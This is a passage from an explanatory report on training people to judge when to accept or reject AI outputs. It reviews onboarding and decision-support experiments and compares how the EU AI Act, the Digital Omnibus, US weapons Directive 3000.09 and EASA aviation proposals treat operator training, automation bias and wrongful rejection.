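| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI after onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI after onboarding, rules also on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Person with AI, rules on screen but no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

Onboarding raised accuracy on the photographs by a statistically significant 5.4 percentage points, and people working with the AI then did better than either people or the AI alone. They also pressed the button to use the AI's answer more often, in 25.5% of cases compared with 16.5%. This suggests fewer wrongful rejections, but the researchers reported only overall accuracy, not wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances separately. The button is an imperfect measure of acceptance, because someone persuaded by the AI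 could enter the same answer by hand.

Another group practised with feedback on examples from regions that a different program had found, but saw no descriptions or rules. They reached 80.4%, which was not significantly better than the result with no lessons. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that the gain from full onboarding did not come only from familiarity with the task. But the 2.2-point difference between the two kinds of training could also be due to chance, so it is unclear how much the descriptions added to ordinary practice.

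Onboarding had no effect on the multiple-choice questions, where the AI was 20 points more accurate than people. Following it was usually right, so people had less to learn about when to ignore it. GPT-3.5's explanations also often included a statement that it couldn't answer the question, which warned even untrained users. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent language can convey more confidence than an answer deserves, though none of its studies tested this directly. If newer models give fewer of these warnings when they are wrong, onboarding may help more.

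### What users want to know first

Before practising with the AI, everyone in the 2023 experiments read a "human-AI card". The card described the AI's inputs and outputs, its training data, the task it was trained to do, and the average accuracy of both the AI and people. It also gave accuracy for different kinds of case. For the photographs, the AI was right on 90% of those with more than five traffic lights, but on 62% of those with one to four.

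A 2019 study partly inspired the card. Cai and colleagues worked with 21 pathologists, doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples, and produced guidelines on what clinicians want to know about an AI before they work with it. Clinicians' wishes are a sensible starting point, but they don't show that the information improves decisions. The 2023 experiments don't show this either, because the groups without lessons also read the card. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the card may explain why these groups did about as well with the AI as the people or the AI did alone, whichever was better.

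### Rating a plan or understanding the situation

Another approach is to make operators examine the evidence before they learn what the AI recommends. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) describes a study of this approach in which two groups of 90 people, recruited online, decided whether a probe should land on Mars. Each person watched instructional videos and completed six practice rounds before making ten decisions.

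All participants saw six charts of the planned landing, showing things such as heating, acceleration and the chance of success. Half the participants also had to rate each chart as good, bad or "maybe". Separately, some participants received background information on satellites, dust storms and the probe's angle of entry, and some of those had to answer questions about it. Participants made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change their decision.

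In the first experiment the AI was always right, so anyone whose final decision differed from its advice had wrongly rejected it. This happened about 10% of the time, both with and without background information. People with the information made better first decisions, but the others caught up once they saw the AI's advice.

In the second experiment, the AI was right only 60% of the time and failed in particular kinds of weather. People with background information followed its wrong advice significantly less often, though they still did so about 40% of the time. Rating the charts had no statistically significant effect on this or any other measure of agreement. Each combination of experimental conditions had only about 15 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

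The background information probably helped because it included the weather, which determined when the AI failed. The charts showed the plan's quality but not the conditions that made the recommendation unreliable. If this explanation is right, operators need to see the conditions in which a system tends to fail, and studying its scores more closely is a poor substitute. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the AI's errors so that novices could detect them. Operators may find it much harder to recognise the conditions that lead to failure in a real system.

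### Forgetting and software updates

An operator may have to use a lesson months after learning it, but the experiments on failures and onboarding did not retest people on a later day. The longest work session, in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, lasted two hours. That experiment showed that one failure can make people check more carefully for that long, but the failure happened at the start of the session rather than in an earlier course.

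Keeping the help on the screen is one way to avoid the problem of forgetting. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) estimated how likely the person and the AI each were to be right in each case, and used the estimates to guide people's decisions about strangers' incomes. In an experiment with 293 participants, this produced more appropriate trust than using the AI's confidence alone, especially when the AI was wrong. But displayed advice does not always help. In the multiple-choice experiment, people who saw rules on the screen without any lessons scored about five points lower and took six seconds longer per question than people who saw no rules, although the lower scores could be due to chance.

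An update to the AI can make a lesson wrong even for people who remember it perfectly. Mozannar and colleagues note that a person's mental model has to change whenever the AI does, but they kept the AI the same throughout their experiment. Suppose an update lowers the invented AI's accuracy on wet streets at night from 85% to 55%. Trainees who still follow the old rule would be right 55% of the time, which is worse than the 58.5% that untrained people would achieve with their usual habit.

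An organisation could check for such changes before release by running the new version on the same photographs. The records of people working alone would still be valid, so the organisation could quickly recalculate which rule is better in each region. Operators would need new lessons only for regions where the rule had changed. However, the organisation would also need fresh records of how operators use the AI, since the first course was meant to change their habits.

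Miller (2022), in *Simulated Extreme Experiential Training for Engaging Automation with*, proposes an experiment to test whether simulator training for drivers of partly automated cars lasts, and whether it helps in situations they have not practised. One group would practise only routine situations, and another would also practise extreme ones. Both would return after about a month to face situations from their training as well as new ones. The proposal has no results yet.

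### Correct answers that experts find strange

Unlike most of the experiments, Miller's proposal also covers correct actions that surprise the driver. It cites research on antilock brakes, which found that some drivers who didn't know the system were surprised by what it did and accidentally kept it from working. In the proposed training, the car would sometimes miss a hazard or raise a false alarm, and sometimes react correctly to a danger the driver couldn't see, so drivers would have to learn when to intervene and when not to.

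In most of the completed experiments, people could understand the right answer once they saw it. They could see whether a photograph contained a traffic light, and could tell from the spacecraft's readings which valve was leaking. The feedback therefore taught them both that the AI was right and why. But a doctor who learns that an early vasopressor was the better choice may still not understand why, and so may not know which other patients the lesson applies to.

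The blurred photographs are a partial exception, because people sometimes had to accept a traffic light they couldn't make out. But they had no professional training that gave them a reason to think the AI was wrong. An expert who rejects a strange output does, and may trust that training more than a short course. It would be unsafe to assume that onboarding works as well for these experts as it did for the public.

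Go could provide a direct test, because KataGo makes strong moves that look bad and, when facing the cyclic attack, real blunders. Researchers could collect positions of both kinds, check them by playing them out many times, and ask professionals whether to accept KataGo's move. One group would have no training, another would study only the program's failures, and a third would study both kinds of position. The researchers would test each group on new positions, on the day of training and a month later, and count accepted strong moves and accepted blunders separately.

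To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in *h* from 60% to 75%, the experiment would need about 150 judgements of strong but strange moves from each group. If each player judged ten such moves, each group would need at least 15 professionals, compared with four grandmasters in the whole AlphaZero study.

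## What the law requires of operator training

The main European and American rules require training and controls that a trained person can understand. They don't require a test like the one proposed for Go players before operators take charge of an AI system, so nobody has to measure how often operators accept correct outputs and how often they accept wrong ones.

### The EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk, such as being a safety component in the electricity supply. Other systems are high-risk because they are part of products already covered by the EU safety rules listed in Annex I. The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it at work. It does not cover systems used only for military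 purposes.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance"
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or overrule its output
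- stop it safely

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It sets no syllabus, minimum hours or examination, so each deployer must decide how much training is enough.

Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to AI systems of any risk level. A delivery company whose routing program is not high-risk must comply with it but not with Articles 14 and 26. Providers and deployers originally had to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level" of literacy among the staff who operate AI for them. Since July 2026 they have only had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", as quoted by 9am, a website for freelancers. Under the new text, they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

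### What the Digital Omnibus changed

This softer wording came from the Digital Omnibus on AI, the first set of amendments to the Act. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the Omnibus was meant to reduce the regulatory burden and deal with acknowledged problems in implementing the Act. Its most important change was to postpone the high-risk duties.

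| Duty | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4, all AI systems | 2 February 2025 | Already in force, with softer wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26, uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, products in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Digital Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, marks no passage as amended. A guide to the changes, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, says the Omnibus rolled back nothing already in force. This is hard to reconcile with Article 4, which had applied for over a year when legislators weakened it. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) more accurately describes Article 4 as kept but "recalibrated".

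Of these three duties, only the general one on AI literacy is in force in December 2026, and an employer can meet it without showing that anyone learned anything.

### American weapons policy

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers both fully autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.

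The directive is more specific about training than the AI Act. The military services must certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities and in the doctrine and tactics for using it. They must also review the training periodically to ensure operators and commanders understand how the system's autonomy works and what its limits are in realistic conditions, including enemy interference.

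The controls must be "readily understandable to trained operators", for instance by making clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. They must also give feedback on the system's status. A display that did this might have helped the Patriot tactical director in 2003, who ordered launchers to be made ready without realising that they would fire by themselves.

Before some autonomous weapons enter service, three senior officials must verify that the training has been "demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgement. This requirement comes closest to demanding evidence that training works. But it doesn't apply to semi-autonomous weapons, or to supervised systems that defend bases against sudden or mass attacks, a category that seems to include Patriot. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. The services' ordinary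 training duties still apply in all these cases.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that the key phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no agreed definition, and that American diplomats said in 2016 that this was deliberate because the right level depends on the situation. A service could therefore certify a crew without testing whether its members can tell right outputs from wrong ones.

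The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons. It covers software that cues targets inside a weapon system, but probably not a separate tool that drafts battle plans, even if the plan determines where the weapons go. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the whole chain of software, from finding a target to attacking it, should be treated as a weapon system, and that training should change to match.

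On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the 2023 directive by 3 September and to review it every year. By early December there were no public reports of a replacement. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) had already warned that a Pentagon memo in January apparently dropped the human-judgement requirement. However, the directive that Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise in June still contained that requirement.

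*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by Congress's watchdog in which officials said that AI projects don't always adhere closely to the Pentagon's AI guidelines.

### European aviation

The AI Act leaves most of the detail on aviation to the sector's own rules, which must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include Article 14 but not Article 26, which is in a different part of the Act. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is drafting the new aviation rules.

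EASA's first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, contains general specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace reports that these cover human factors and technical assurance, and apply to Level 1 AI, which assists people, and Level 2 AI, which works with them as a team. An aid that suggests a turn to an air traffic controller would probably be Level 1. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to fit these specifications into the rules for each part of aviation.

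In a September 2026 summary of its approach, EASA calls for "a clear and workable human role", including training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery, and says that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. Users should get the information they need to understand a system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs, in as much detail as the situation requires. For example, a controller with 15 seconds to judge a turn needs a different explanation from an engineer investigating it the next day.

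EASA has also opened a ten-week consultation on a third version of its technical guidance. The new version adds both Level 3, a more advanced level of AI, and reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method by which AlphaGo and the AI fighter pilots developed some of their strangest moves. This document is guidance and the 2025 specifications are a proposal, so neither yet requires employers to train anyone.

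Some advice to the industry is already out of date. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes a recommendation that flight schools start with Level 1 systems and train their staff because Article 4 requires "a sufficient level of AI literacy". Article 4 no longer sets that standard, though training staff is still sensible.

### The grid engineer's two minutes

The case of the grid engineer from the first section illustrates what the rules would mean in practice. Suppose the aid correctly recommends relieving an overloaded line by switching off a healthy one, and the engineer has two minutes to accept or reject the advice. Suppose also that it is 2028 and regulators treat the aid as a safety component, so Articles 14 and 26 apply. The American directive and EASA's proposals would not cover a power grid, but the table shows what their standards would require if they did.

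| Rule | What it would require | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | An aid whose limits the engineer can understand and whose output the engineer can interpret and overrule | Whether the engineer can check this switch within two minutes |
| Article 26 | A trained, competent engineer with authority to decide | What the training contains and how anyone tests it |
| Article 4 | Some support for the engineer's AI literacy | Whether the engineer learns anything |
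| Directive 3000.09 | Certified training in the aid's capabilities and limits, and a display of what it will do by itself | Whether the engineer can recognise a correct but strange recommendation |
| EASA's proposed approach | Training for a workable role, and an explanation that suits a two-minute decision | How much training is enough |

The engineer could reject the recommendation, and the overloaded line could fail, without anyone having broken these rules. Article 14 lets the engineer overrule the aid "in any particular situation" and doesn't require a reason. The company may also have met its duties if the engineer was trained and competent in general.

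The company could still base better training on the existing wording of Article 14, which mentions both interpreting a system's output correctly and understanding what the system can do. An engineer who mistakes a correct recommendation for a sensor fault has misinterpreted the output and doesn't fully understand what the aid can do. A course could therefore mix cases in which switching off a healthy line relieves another with cases in which a faulty sensor produced the same advice. The law allows such a course, but a company that teaches only how to override the aid could probably argue that it also complies.

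### Which mistake the rules name

Article 14 explicitly names automation bias, the cause of wrongful acceptance. It has no matching clause on relying too little on a system, and neither Article 4 nor Article 26 mentions that problem. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) notes that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and reports finding no explanation for this in the legislative history.

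Article 14 also lists "unexpected performance" alongside anomalies and dysfunctions as something to detect and address, which encourages overseers to treat a surprising output as a fault. Its strictest rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions for police and border control, a deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, but a decision to reject one needs no confirmation.

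To see the effect of that rule, suppose each checker confirms 90% of correct identifications and 30% of wrong ones, and the two judge independently. Both will confirm 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of correct identifications and 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of wrong ones. Adding the second checker therefore reduces wrongful acceptances from 30% to 9% of wrong identifications, but raises wrongful rejections from 10% to 19% of correct ones. In practice, two people with the same training will often make the same mistake, so both changes would be smaller.

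The American directive also concentrates on wrongful acceptance. It defines an "unintended engagement", such as an attack on a friendly aircraft, but has no term for failing to attack a real threat. However, under its definition of failure, reducing risk doesn't mean "never engaging targets", and weapons must still meet their mission's objectives. So the Pentagon recognises that inaction has drawbacks, though it doesn't require training against wrongful rejection. EASA's summary doesn't emphasise one error over the other.

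### Is the emphasis justified?

The main argument for the training requirement is that a machine's errors can harm people who never agreed to rely on the machine. Someone wrongly identified by a camera may be arrested, while a missed identification usually leaves the police where they were before. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised a similar concern about the new American directive, asking how it would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons or targeting recommendations. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that weaker safeguards risk "friendly fire and civilian harm".

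The strength of this argument depends on how much worse one error is than the other. Let *p* be the chance that an output is right, *A* the harm from accepting a wrong one and *R* the harm from rejecting a right one. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*, and rejecting has an expected cost of *pR*. The operator should therefore accept when

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*).

If wrongly accepting a system's output does nine times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it, the operator should be more than 90% sure the output is correct before accepting it. If the two errors are equally harmful, 50% is enough. A law that makes operators more suspicious is reasonable in the first case but not in the second.

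A further, practical reason not to make wrongful rejection a separate offence is that employers might then press operators to accept more outputs, as UPS did with its target for following ORION. Operators who feared punishment for overruling the machine would no longer be much of a safeguard.

But rejecting correct output also harms third parties. Thousands of people may lose power if the grid engineer rejects the correct switching operation, and a patient may die if a doctor rejects an unusual but correct dose. Rejection is the cautious choice only when doing nothing, or doing what people did before, is reasonably safe.

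Awareness of automation bias may not prevent it. In Bahner and colleagues' spacecraft experiment, most participants who received only a warning still overlooked the first fault the aid missed. Laux and Ruschemeier question whether the Act should require only awareness, since system design and working conditions also cause the bias.

A warning that works could still make operators reject good and bad outputs alike. In the first section's worked example, lowering the acceptance of both kinds of strange output by ten percentage points would lose 0.56 correct results per 100 cases and gain 0.36. This is a small net loss, so more suspicion is not always safer. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* says that people don't always judge AI decisions well, partly because it isn't always clear how a model reached them.

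Regulators could correct the imbalance without requiring operators to obey the machine. Technical standards under Article 14 could call for providers to test their systems with trained operators and publish the share of correct outputs the operators accepted and the share of wrong outputs they accepted. A deployer could then see whether a course had improved operators' judgement or only made them more suspicious.
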